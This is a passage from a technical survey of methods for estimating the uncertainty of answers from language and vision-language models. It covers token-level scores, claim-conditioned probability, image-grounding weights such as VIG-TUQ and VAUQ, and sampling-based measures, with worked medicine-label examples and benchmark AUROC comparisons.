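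The first test used Winoground, which has 400 examples with two images and two captions each. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". An image-text matching score for the whole caption picked the right image for both captions in 10.25% of examples. Using the mean token probability instead raised this to 27.00%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. People score 88.5%.

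The comparison also changed both the score and the model, because the matching score came from the model before it was fine-tuned on captions. The task was also easy for the mean, because the same caption was scored against two images, so the effects of length and filler largely cancelled. When the task was to choose between two captions for one image, the mean did slightly worse than the matching score (29.25% against 30.75%).

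Petryk and colleagues used only the probability of the verb as the score on about 6,500 examples where one of two images showed the wrong action. This gave 89.47% accuracy, compared with 81.23% for the matching score.

Token scores also helped keep OFA from mentioning objects that weren't in the image. The model produced a ranked list of 25 candidate captions, and the system chose the first one in which every object word scored above a threshold. Each object word's score was the lowest score among its tokens. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 2.79% to 1.81%. A separately trained confidence estimator did only a little better, at 1.74%.

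In these object and verb tests, the researchers knew in advance which words to check, which they wouldn't for open-ended questions. The next two methods are meant to identify automatically which part of the uncertainty matters.

### Claim-conditioned probability

A model's next-word probabilities can be spread out because of uncertainty about which fact to state next, how to word it, or what the fact itself is. Fadeeva and colleagues argue that only the last kind of uncertainty bears on whether the answer is true. Their method, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), is designed to remove the other two.

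It works word by word:

1. Take the ten most probable candidates for the position, including the word the model wrote.
2. Put each candidate in place of that word and compare the new text with the original, using an entailment model. This is a small classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.
3. If the new text implies the original, count the candidate as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, count it as a rival version of the same fact. If it does neither, treat it as the start of a different claim and leave it out.
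4. Divide the probability of the candidates with the same meaning by the probability of those and the rivals together.

As a formula,

CCP(word) = Σ p(same meaning) / [Σ p(same meaning) + Σ p(contradicts)].

Function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words.

Here is the calculation for the medicine box, with invented candidates for the remaining positions.

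| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicts | Different claim | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofen" 0.55 | "Advil" 0.25 | "naproxen" 0.10 | "200" 0.10 | 0.89 |
| "200" 0.40 | none | "400" 0.38, "300" 0.10 | "tablets" 0.12 | 0.45 |
| "mg" 0.99 | "milligrams" 0.01 | none | none | 1.00 |
| "tablets" 0.80 | "pills" 0.15 | "capsules" 0.05 | none | 0.95 |

The product is 0.38, compared with 0.17 for the raw probabilities. Most of the doubt about "ibuprofen" disappears because it came from the possibility of using a brand name or stating the strength first. The doubt about the strength rightly remains.

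Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by text-only models and split into single claims. An automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia labelled the English claims. For Mistral 7B, CCP reached an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.60 for maximum entropy and 0.59 for the product of probabilities. On 100 claims that another model wrote and people checked by hand, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for entropy. The hand-checked set is small, but the advantage held for all four models in the English tests.

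The rule for combining word scores mattered less than removing irrelevant candidates. Replacing the product of CCPs with a mean or a minimum changed AUROC by at most 0.02, which is within the margin of error.

Errors by the entailment model can badly distort the score. If it wrongly labels "ibuprofen 400" as meaning the same as "ibuprofen 200", the CCP of "200" rises from 0.45 to 0.89 and the product from 0.38 to 0.75, which makes the answer look about twice as reliable. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave the entailment model the whole preceding sentence instead of only the words of the claim, it labelled many more candidates as having the same meaning, apparently because most of the text was identical. AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59.

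Long answers cause a different failure. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) computed CCP for entire responses to science and maths questions. The responses averaged about 2,400 tokens on the hardest dataset. The product fell to nearly zero whether or not the answer was correct, because multiplying many values even slightly below 1 gives a tiny number. A thousand words with a CCP of 0.99 each, for example, give 0.00004. Fadeeva and colleagues designed the product for single claims, so the result is a reason to split long answers into claims before scoring them. It is little evidence of how CCP performs on a four-word answer.

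The two published timings of CCP disagree. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it took 8% longer to run than the plain product, or 3% longer with a smaller entailment model that worked equally well, not counting the time needed to split the text into claims. Hoche and colleagues, who applied CCP to answers about photos, report 3.35 seconds per answer, compared with 1.01 for entropy. The two studies used different hardware and software, so anyone planning to use CCP should time it on their own system.

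### Token-SAR

Token-SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") keeps the token probabilities but changes how much each token counts. In Duan and colleagues' motivating example, a model asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume answers "density of an object." The word "density" alone answers the question, but "of" contributes a very large share of the uncertainty.

To find out how much a token matters, the method deletes it and checks how far the meaning moves. A similarity model g compares two texts and returns a number from 0 to 1. The relevance of token *i* is

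R(i) = 1 − g(question and answer, question and answer without token *i*).

Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights that sum to 1, and the score is the weighted sum of the negative log-likelihoods:

Token-SAR = Σ w(i) × (−log p(i)), where w(i) = R(i) / Σ R(j).

Token-SAR is therefore a weighted mean. If all tokens were equally relevant, it would equal the ordinary mean, and for a one-token answer it equals that token's negative log-likelihood.

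If the relevances for the medicine box are 0.30 for "ibuprofen", 0.50 for "200" and 0.10 each for "mg" and "tablets", the score is 0.66, of which 0.46 comes from the strength, "200". Adding "The label says", with a relevance of 0.01 per token, lowers the score only to 0.64. The same addition lowered the ordinary mean from 0.44 to 0.26.

Token-SAR depends on the similarity model to detect which tokens matter. The texts with and without "200" are both about ibuprofen tablets, so a model trained to compare topics might rate them as nearly identical. If "200" then had a weight of 0.05, the strength would contribute 0.05 to the score instead of 0.46, and the most dangerous error in the answer would barely affect the score. Token-SAR also doesn't distinguish between alternatives that state a different fact and synonyms, so the 0.25 probability assigned to "Advil" still counts as uncertainty about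 the drug.

On text, Token-SAR improves only slightly on the sum or the mean, whichever does better. In the two tests by Duan and colleagues described earlier, it averaged 0.678 with instruction-tuned models and 0.715 with the older ones, in each case 0.003 above the better of the two. It is still useful when we don't know in advance which of them will do better. But Duan and colleagues computed the scores from several sampled answers per question and graded a separate greedy answer, so their figures don't measure how well an answer's Token-SAR score predicts whether that same answer is correct. Their larger improvements come from a second component that compares the samples with each other.

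The evidence for the underlying idea is also weaker than it looks. Duan and colleagues found that low-relevance tokens account for most of the total uncertainty. But most tokens have low relevance, so their large total doesn't mean that a typical low-relevance token is especially uncertain.

### How the repairs do on images

Hoche and colleagues tested both methods on seven vision-language models. The fourth dataset in the table, AdVQA, consists of questions that people wrote to make such models answer incorrectly. The figures are average AUROCs.

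| Method | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| CCP | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 | 3.35 |
| Token-SAR | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.564 | 1.56 |

CCP scored higher than entropy only on AdVQA, where their 95% intervals overlap. Token-SAR scored lowest on every dataset, and its interval lies entirely below entropy's on all but VQA-RAD. On this evidence, neither method is worth the extra computation.

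One possible reason is that answers to visual questions tend to be short, so they contain little filler to remove. The repairs also use only the text to assess wording and importance, so they don't treat a token differently when it depends heavily on the photo. Hoche and colleagues get better results by weighting tokens by their reliance on the image, which the next section explains.

### When nearly all the probability goes to one option

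All these scores assume that the probabilities still vary with the model's chance of being right. Müller and colleagues tested this on text-only models from five developers, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models four-option questions, asked them to answer with a single letter and used that letter's probability as the confidence. The questions ranged from factual recall to graduate-level science.

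Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, including those they got wrong. Müller and colleagues call this polarization. The corresponding base models, which were only pretrained, spread their probabilities more and were mostly better calibrated. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception.

Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral chose an option early in the reasoning and then gave its letter a probability near 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 discussed several options at length, and their probabilities stayed more spread out.

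The paper hypothesizes that the developers' training methods explain the split, but the developers don't disclose enough to test this. Mistral has instruction-tuned models that aren't polarized and a reasoning model that is, so the cause is unlikely to be a single training method used across each company.

Polarization can go unnoticed if a paper reports only ECE, because ECE is low whenever confidence is nearly constant and matches the model's accuracy. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the confidence scores themselves.

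They also conclude that polarized scores can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones at all, so no later rescaling can help. Their main analysis doesn't establish this, because they judge the scores by calibration and don't use the AUROCs they list to evaluate the methods. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.99999 look the same on a calibration plot, but the first has a negative log-likelihood a hundred times larger, and a threshold between them might still catch mistakes.

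It is also unclear how far the result applies to open-ended answers about images. The experiment measured one letter out of four, and that letter is easy to predict once the argument for it is written out. Similarly, if a model writes "The print reads 200 mg, so each tablet contains 200 mg" in an open-ended answer, the second "200" will probably get a very high probability because the first is already there. The mean then falls for the same reason as with "The label says", and the probability of the first "200" better reflects the model's doubt about the strength.

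Müller and colleagues advise checking that token confidences still separate right answers from wrong ones before applying a threshold to them. The check should use unrounded log-probabilities, because rounding to two decimals would leave most of a polarized model's scores tied.

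## Measuring what the image contributes to the uncertainty

The scores in the last section depend on the photo only through the model's probabilities, so they don't show how much of the model's confidence comes from the photo. A model can give "200 mg" the same high probability whether it read the print or relied on ibuprofen often coming in that strength. Several methods try to separate these cases by measuring how much an answer, or each word in it, depends on the image.

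### How answers about photos go wrong

A text-only model can misunderstand a question or lack the knowledge to answer it. A vision-language model can also misperceive a clear photo, receive one that is too dark or blurred to read, or answer from its language prior even when the relevant detail is visible.

When a model says that a blue orange is orange, its language prior has outweighed the image. Suppose the model gives "orange" a probability of 0.97 and "blue" 0.03. The entropy is only 0.13, compared with 1.22 for the doubtful strength on the ibuprofen box, so almost any useful threshold would accept the wrong colour.

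*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure with ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with an image that fits common knowledge and one that contradicts it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on the images that fit and 0.48 on those that didn't. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were 0.68 and 0.45. Entropy was therefore no better than chance on the questions where the model most needed to look at the image.

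### Removing, corrupting or tracing the image

The most direct way to measure how much the model relies on the image is to run it again on the question and the finished answer without the image, and compare its predictions at each token with the original ones. This takes one extra pass, because the model doesn't have to generate a new answer.

Hoche and colleagues compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer, with and without the photo. In all seven of their models, removing the photo changed the hidden states more for correct answers than for wrong ones, and more for confident answers than for uncertain ones. The gap between correct and wrong answers was usually a little smaller than the gap between confident and uncertain ones.

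*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) argues that training on images can change a language model so much that text-only input becomes unfamiliar to it. Some of the change in the predictions when the image is removed may then come from the unfamiliar input instead of the missing evidence.

Corrupting the image keeps the input closer to normal. The system can blur the photo, add noise or hide one region, but the result then depends on which corruption it uses and how much. (VL-Uncertainty and VASE, which the next section compares with other methods, sample answers to altered images, and some training methods use altered images as a signal.)

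Measuring the image's contribution from the model's attention doesn't require altering the image. Attention weights set how much each input position contributes when the model computes a token. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights. Adding up the weights on the image tokens gives the image's share of the attention, using only the original run.

What this share means depends on where the image enters the language model. Hoche and colleagues distinguish three designs:

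- In early fusion, a separately trained encoder processes the photo, and its output joins the text before the language model's first layer. LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics2 work this way.
- In late fusion, the encoder's output enters inside the language model's layers. Idefics-9B does this.
- In native fusion, a simple conversion puts image patches into the same format as words, and a single network learns from both from the start. The paper's example is Qwen3.5.

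In early and native fusion, attention heads divide their weight between image and text tokens, so the image's share varies from word to word. Late fusion can use cross-attention heads, which attend only to the image, so their weights on the image always add up to 1.

More generally, *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (Jeong, Choi and Yu, 2026) points out that attention shows where a model routes information, but not how strongly the image supports a particular word. A model could attend heavily to a blurred digit and get nothing useful from it.

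### VIG-TUQ step by step

Visual-grounding token uncertainty quantification (VIG-TUQ) is Hoche and colleagues' method. It combines removal with attention to decide how much each token's entropy should count:

1. Record the entropy H(t) of each token while the model answers with the photo.
2. Run the model on the same answer without the photo. At each token, compare the two probability distributions P and Q using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, d(t) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M is the average of P and Q. It is 0 if the photo makes no difference and at most log 2, or 0.69.
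3. At one chosen layer, average the image's share of attention over the heads to get a(t).
4. Divide each d(t) by the sum of the divergences over the answer, and each a(t) by the sum of the attention shares.
5. Combine the results, using two coefficients chosen in advance:

VIG-TUQ = Σ [α_J × d(t)/Σd + α_A × a(t)/Σa] × H(t).

Here is the calculation for "ibuprofen 200 mg tablets", using the candidates from the earlier CCP table and invented values for the photo's influence. The coefficients are 1 for divergence and 4 for attention, the values Hoche and colleagues chose for one model on OK-VQA. We divide the weights by 5 so they sum to 1, which doesn't change the ranking of answers.

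| Token | Entropy | Divergence | Attention on image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ibuprofen" | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| "200" | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| "mg" | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| "tablets" | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The VIG-TUQ score is 0.99, compared with 0.76 for the plain mean of the entropies. VIG-TUQ is also less sensitive to filler. Suppose we add "The label says" to the start of the answer, and each new token has an entropy of 0.10, an attention share of 0.02 and no divergence. The plain mean then falls by more than a third, while VIG-TUQ falls by less than a tenth, to 0.90.

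The divergence for "200" is low because the run without the photo still includes the word "ibuprofen". Suppose that run gives "tablets" a probability of 0.50, "200" 0.25, "400" 0.20 and "300" 0.05. The photo raises the probability of a number, but the likely numbers were already predictable from the text. Divergence alone would therefore give the strength 14% of the weight and the drug's name 80%. A strength that is easy to guess from the name gets little weight, even though such a guess is one of the errors we most want to catch. In this example, attention compensates for the low divergence.

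### How much the weighting helps

Hoche and colleagues tested VIG-TUQ on the same seven models and four datasets as CCP and Token-SAR. These are the average AUROCs.

| Method | OK-VQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| Divergence weights only | 0.628 | 0.664 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 1.32 |
| Attention weights only | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 1.21 |
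| VIG-TUQ | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |

VIG-TUQ beat token entropy in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the improvement came from attention, since divergence alone clearly beat entropy only on VizWiz. On AdVQA, VIG-TUQ tied with CCP, but CCP took more than twice as long.

The consistency is better evidence than the paper's error margins. These margins appear as 95% intervals in the table of averages but as standard deviations in the text. Their size fits standard deviations better, because with 500 VQA-RAD questions we would expect a standard deviation of about 0.025 for a single model, and the reported margin is 0.027. The intervals quoted in earlier sections may therefore be too narrow.

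Unlike token entropy, VIG-TUQ also has settings to tune. For each pair of model and dataset, the researchers used training data to choose the attention layer and a whole number from 0 to 5 for each coefficient. The chosen settings varied a lot, with only divergence used for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA-RAD, for example, and only attention for Qwen3.5-2B on OK-VQA. In the cases they checked, settings chosen with 100 training examples worked about as well as those chosen with 1,000.

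To see whether the method needs this much tuning, they also tested each model with one setting for all four datasets. The average gain over token entropy fell from 0.029 to 0.023, so most of it remained. They report that every model's gain exceeded the standard deviation of either estimate, but Qwen3.5-2B gained 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.015. A test on a fifth dataset would be more informative, because someone deploying the method will have questions unlike those in any of the four.

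### Why a confident guess still passes

Normalizing the weights within each answer gives every answer the same total weight, so the weights don't show how much an answer as a whole relies on the image. If the image changes every prediction in one answer a hundred times as much as the corresponding prediction in another, the two answers still get identical weights.

In the blue orange example, if the model answers with the single token "orange", that token gets all the weight, and the score is its entropy of 0.13 multiplied by a constant. VIG-TUQ therefore ranks one-token answers exactly as token entropy does. It can't flag a confident guess among them, because the guess has low entropy.

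This also weakens the link between the method and its motivation. In the hidden-state experiment, correct answers relied on the photo more than wrong answers did. VIG-TUQ doesn't use that difference between answers, because it compares only tokens within the same answer.

Hoche and colleagues provide better support with a test that split each answer's tokens into two halves by how much they relied on the photo. The average entropy of the half that relied more on the photo separated right from wrong answers better than that of the other half. VIG-TUQ therefore seems to help by reducing the influence of filler, which Token-SAR failed to do on the same datasets.

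The researchers also tested whether attention identifies important parts of the image. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VQA-RAD, they hid the 10% of image tokens with the most attention and recomputed the average token probability. Its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.57, but only to 0.63 when they hid the same number at random. But VIG-TUQ uses attention to compare words in the answer, not parts of the image, so this test supports the method only indirectly.

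The results for Idefics-9B are harder to explain. On all four datasets, its chosen settings use only attention. For cross-attention heads, the formula as written gives every token an image share of 1, so the weights are equal and the score is the plain mean entropy. Yet the model's average AUROC rose from 0.629 to 0.660. The baseline may combine token entropies in another way, or the code may differ from the formula.

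### VAUQ and the drop in uncertainty

Vision-aware uncertainty quantification (VAUQ), by Park and colleagues, measures how much the photo reduces the uncertainty of the whole answer. It takes the average token entropy twice, once with the full photo and once with its most attended patches hidden. The difference is the Image-Information Score (IS):

IS = H(hidden) − H(photo), and VAUQ = H(photo) − α × IS.

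An answer's uncertainty score is reduced if the model's confidence in it drops when the key image region is removed, but barely changes if that confidence stays the same. The invented examples below show how this affects the ranking.

| Answer | H(photo) | H(hidden) | VAUQ, α = 1 | VAUQ, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, read from the photo | 0.13 | 1.33 | −1.07 | −2.27 |
| Confident, guessed from the words | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
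| Hesitant, read from the photo | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Entropy can't separate the first two answers, but VAUQ can with either setting. The value of α determines whether the guess looks riskier than the hesitant reading. Park and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.5 and 1.5, and higher values suited tasks that depend more on the image.

The ViLP results show the same trade-off. These are AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

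| Score | Image fits common knowledge | Image contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| IS alone | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| VAUQ | 0.84 | 0.70 |

VAUQ recovers most of the performance that entropy loses on the contradictory images, without doing worse on the others. On ViLP as a whole, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.55 for perplexity. The lead was smaller on MMVet, a more varied set of questions (0.82 against 0.79).

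Hiding something relevant in the photo matters more than exactly which part is hidden. On VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the image region containing the evidence for each answer, hiding that region gave LLaVA an AUROC of 0.79. Hiding the most attended patches gave 0.78, blanking the whole photo gave 0.75, and hiding random patches gave 0.73.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary between datasets and even between examples. But VAUQ still worked well when they tuned the settings for LLaVA-1.5-7B on one dataset and applied them to others. On CVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about visual perception, VAUQ scored 0.73 with settings tuned on CVBench itself and 0.72 with settings tuned on MMVet.

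An answer can be wrong even when the image greatly reduces the model's uncertainty. If a model confidently misreads a 5 in a photo as a 6, the photo still reduces its uncertainty, so VAUQ treats the misreading as well supported. And if the question alone makes the right answer obvious, VAUQ gives that answer no credit for using the image.

VAUQ can also miss a case where the photo changes the model's answer. Suppose the model would say "orange" with a probability of 0.97 without the photo, but correctly says "blue" with a probability of 0.97 after seeing it. The entropy is 0.13 both times, so IS is zero. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions would be 0.56, close to its maximum, so it may be worth testing as a score for whole answers without VIG-TUQ's normalization.

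The published figures don't show whether VAUQ or VIG-TUQ is better, because they come from different datasets, and GPT-5 labelled the answers for one while Llama-3.1-8B labelled them for the other.

### Why each word may need its own baseline

Both methods interpret a given amount of visual influence the same way for every word. Jeong and colleagues show why this may be wrong, using a different measure of visual evidence. Their method, ReWEIGH, applies the model's output layer to the hidden state of each image token, which ranks the whole vocabulary at each position in the image. The evidence for a word is the average, across these positions, of 1 divided by the word's rank. For example, if "cup" ranks first at one of four positions, tenth at another and hundredth at the other two, its evidence is 0.28.

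ReWEIGH uses ranks because probabilities at different positions aren't comparable. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the tenth-ranked word was typically about 14 times as probable at positions near the top of the range as at positions near the bottom.

Even with ranks, 66% of the variation in evidence came from differences between words, and the rest from differences between images for the same word. An evidence level of 0.28 could therefore be ordinary for one word and unusually high for another. Jeong and colleagues took each word's median evidence over 500 unlabelled photos as its baseline. In both models they tested, these baselines predicted typical evidence on 4,969 other photos with over 90% less error than a single baseline for all words.

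ReWEIGH uses the baselines during generation to lower the logit of any candidate word that has less evidence than usual. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 15.6% to 12.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 9.6% to 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The same problem could affect VIG-TUQ. If numbers usually draw more attention to the image than words such as "tablets" do, a high weight on "200" may partly reflect the type of word. But Jeong and colleagues measured ranks, not attention shares or divergences, and designed ReWEIGH to change answers, not to predict which are wrong, so baselines for VIG-TUQ still need to be tested.

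ReWEIGH's evidence also doesn't depend on the question. A medicine box labeled "50 mg" and "28 tablets" may support both numbers, whichever one the user asks about. Scoring an answer would require checking that the number comes from the right part of the label.

### Damaged photos and leading prompts

Experiments with damaged photos show that a model's confidence may change little when the evidence disappears. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) added noise, blur and compression to images at five levels of severity. They tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. Because these models didn't provide token probabilities, they asked each one to state its confidence in its answer.

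In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it said there was nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence. On the harder questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the damage to the image increased. The models did worst on counting tasks, where they had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the right number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it.

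The study collected more than 3,700 answers but used only 78 questions, and its models are now old. It also left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so a model could improve its results by refusing hard questions. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on the hard set and had the lowest ECE there. Refusing to read an illegible label is sensible, but a fair comparison should also report how many questions each model answered.

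Token probabilities can fail in the same way. In the experiments with two small models described earlier, severe underexposure cut Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 0.99 to 0.22, while its average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC of that probability was 0.62, with a 95% interval that included 0.5.

The high AUROCs in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* are also based on few mistakes. With about 100 food photos per condition and an accuracy of 0.99, the AUROC of 0.92 on undamaged photos depends on a single wrong answer. The questions were multiple choice, so a model shown a nearly black photo still had to pick a dish. Token probabilities might respond more when the model can answer in its own words.

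VAUQ should in principle do better on very dark photos. Hiding part of a black photo changes little, so the answer would score low on visual support. But this would help only if VAUQ's settings let that low score outweigh the answer's low entropy, and only a test on such photos can show whether they do.

The text of the prompt can also hide a model's uncertainty about the image. Liu and colleagues found that prompt effects are largest when a model is unsure, which fits earlier findings that unsure language models tend to copy information from the input. Low confidence went with a larger underestimate of epistemic uncertainty, but it didn't significantly affect whether aleatoric uncertainty was overestimated or underestimated.

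This is a practical problem when a label is blurred. The question "Is this the 50 mg box?" suggests an answer, and the blurred photo gives the model little evidence for a different one. A neutral question such as "What strength are these tablets?" is safer.

### Comparing images with text

Comparing the biography results with the photo results doesn't isolate the effect of the image, because the models, questions, answer lengths and labelling methods also differed. CCP, for example, had a slightly higher AUROC on Mistral 7B's biographies than it averaged on the photo datasets, but this doesn't establish that images make uncertainty harder to estimate. Seifi and colleagues left a matched comparison with text-only models to future work.

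A few studies come closer to measuring the image's contribution. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) gave models questions about the order of events in a video, with four answer options presented as either text or images, and measured how widely each model's probability spread over the options. Gemini 2.5 Pro was overconfident with both formats and showed almost no difference between them. Qwen2.5-72B was less confident overall and much more uncertain when the options were images.

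Both models had low accuracy on this task, so Qwen's greater uncertainty was more appropriate. The result also shows that any effect of the image may depend on the model. But the comparison changed only the format of the options, and a wider spread of probabilities doesn't show that a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Other designs match more of the input between the conditions they compare. *Words or Vision* (2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities to define a model's certainty on the same question with only an image, only text or both. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) compares stated confidence across text and images, which is a different signal from token probability.

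For the tablet box, a matched test would ask the same model the same question twice, once with the photo and once with an exact transcription of the label. The same judge would grade both answers, and the test would report AUROC and calibration for each format. People would have to be able to read the label in the photo, or the transcription would contain more information than the photo. Text-only input might also be unfamiliar to a model trained on images, so the test should include the language model from which the vision-language model was built.

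## Choosing between token scores, self-assessment and repeated sampling

Two alternatives to token scores are self-assessment, which asks the model whether its answer is right, and repeated sampling, which has the model answer several times and checks how much the answers differ. Some versions of these methods need only the model's text output, so they also work with services that don't return token probabilities.

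### Asking the model about its answer

An abstention prompt tells the model to write "unknown" if it can't answer confidently. This gives a yes-or-no flag, so it can't be used to rank the answers the model does give by confidence.

To measure verbalized confidence, Seifi and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100% in a fixed format. They assign the maximum uncertainty to any output that their program can't read.

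P(true) requires a second prompt that shows the model the question and its own answer, then offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The system records the probability of each option. Several tokens can begin the same option, such as "A" and "True", so the system adds their probabilities before dividing by the total for both options. If the tokens for "true" total 0.60 and those for "false" total 0.20, P(true) is 0.75 and the uncertainty score is 0.25. The probabilities should come from the raw logits, because the usual sampling cutoffs can force the score to 0.5 or 1.

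### Comparing the meanings of several answers

Semantic entropy uses an entailment model to compare sampled answers in pairs, and groups two answers together if each implies the other. Here are five invented samples for the question "What strength are these tablets?"

| Sampled answer | Group | Geometric mean of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" | 50 mg | 0.80 |
| "The tablets are 50 mg each" | 50 mg | 0.70 |
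| "50 milligrams" | 50 mg | 0.40 |
| "60 mg" | 60 mg | 0.50 |
| "80 mg" | 80 mg | 0.30 |

The simplest version counts the answers in each group. The shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, which gives an entropy of 0.95. Without grouping, five different wordings would give log 5, or 1.61.

Seifi and colleagues instead weight each answer by its token probabilities. The groups then total 1.90, 0.50 and 0.30, and dividing by their sum, 2.70, gives shares of 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11. The entropy falls to 0.80. If all five samples had said "60 mg", the entropy would be zero with or without the weighting, so a misreading repeated in every sample would look certain.

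Grouping also treats a partial match as no match. "Ibuprofen 200 mg tablets" implies "ibuprofen", but not the reverse, so the two answers are as separate as "ibuprofen" and "naproxen". *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces the groups with degrees of similarity. In the version that Seifi and colleagues tested, it works as follows:

1. Connect each pair of samples with a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the number of directions in which one implies the other.
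2. Build the graph's Laplacian matrix L, which has each sample's total weight on the diagonal and minus the pair weights elsewhere.
3. Compute the similarity matrix K = exp(−0.3L) and scale it so that its diagonal sums to 1.
4. Take the entropy of the eigenvalues of K, −Σ λ log λ. It is high when the answers spread over many unrelated meanings.

Suppose five of ten samples give one answer and five give another. The table compares the two measures, using counts for semantic entropy.

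| Relation between the two answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each implies the other | 0 | 0.15 |
| One implies the other | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neither implies the other | 0.69 | 1.37 |

Two further methods change the image and the question to test how stable the answer is. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) alters both without changing their meaning, then computes semantic entropy over the answers. In the later comparison, Seifi and colleagues blur the image by increasing amounts and have a language model rephrase the question.

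Vision-amplified semantic entropy (VASE) contrasts the distribution of meanings in answers to the original image with the distribution for a noisy copy, and uses the entropy of the result as the score. If "60 mg" is just as common when the model can't read the label, it probably comes from the language prior. *UniVRSE* (2025) describes this approach for medical images. *VIHD* (2026) intervenes in the decoder layers that depend most on the image, and reports better detection than earlier methods on three medical datasets, though with only two models.

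### What the methods require

| Method | Access | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt | Text | 1 |
| Verbalized confidence | Text | 1 |
| P(true) | Probabilities of the two options | 2 |
| Token entropy | All next-token probabilities | 1, or 2 with a second generation |
| Semantic or kernel language entropy, ten samples | Text | 11 |
| VL-Uncertainty, ten samples | Text | 11 |
| VASE, five samples | Text | 6 |

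These compute figures include the original answer. They count P(true) as a full pass, although it usually outputs only about one token and so takes much less compute than writing a long answer again. They exclude the entailment model, which may have to make 90 comparisons for ten samples.

VASE would need eleven passes if it took five samples from each image. That would help explain why it did about as well as semantic entropy with ten samples and better than semantic entropy with five.

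### Twelve models and three answer lengths

Seifi and colleagues compared the methods on twelve open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from two generations each of InternVL and Qwen-VL, in three sizes. They answered questions from five benchmarks, one of which appears twice:

- **Short answers:** ScienceQA (2,017 questions) and MMMU (825) are multiple choice. MM-Vet (218) asks for a brief answer in the model's own words.
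- **Sentence-length answers:** FSVQA asks for a complete sentence. The study used 200 of its questions.
- **Long answers:** LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions. The researchers also reused the MM-Vet questions with an instruction to answer in detail.

The table gives average AUROCs. All the entropy figures except those in the second entropy row come from the answers themselves, which the models generated at a temperature of 0.1.

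| Method | Short | Sentence | Long | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention prompt | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| VASE | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
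| VL-Uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Altering the images and questions didn't help on average. In a separate test on part of the data, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 with or without blurred images, and 0.66 with rephrased questions. Blurring may still help with particular photos, such as the one of the ambiguous bag described earlier.

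Verbalized confidence did poorly because 80.7% of the parseable scores were the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct. The program couldn't parse 9.6% of outputs, and larger models didn't reliably do better on either problem.

### Temperature and short answers

When Seifi and colleagues measured maximum token entropy at temperature 1, it rose from 0.62 to 0.75 on short answers. A temperature of 0.1 multiplies every gap between logits by ten, which cuts the entropy of the first token in the answer about the tablet box from 0.95 to about 0.0005.

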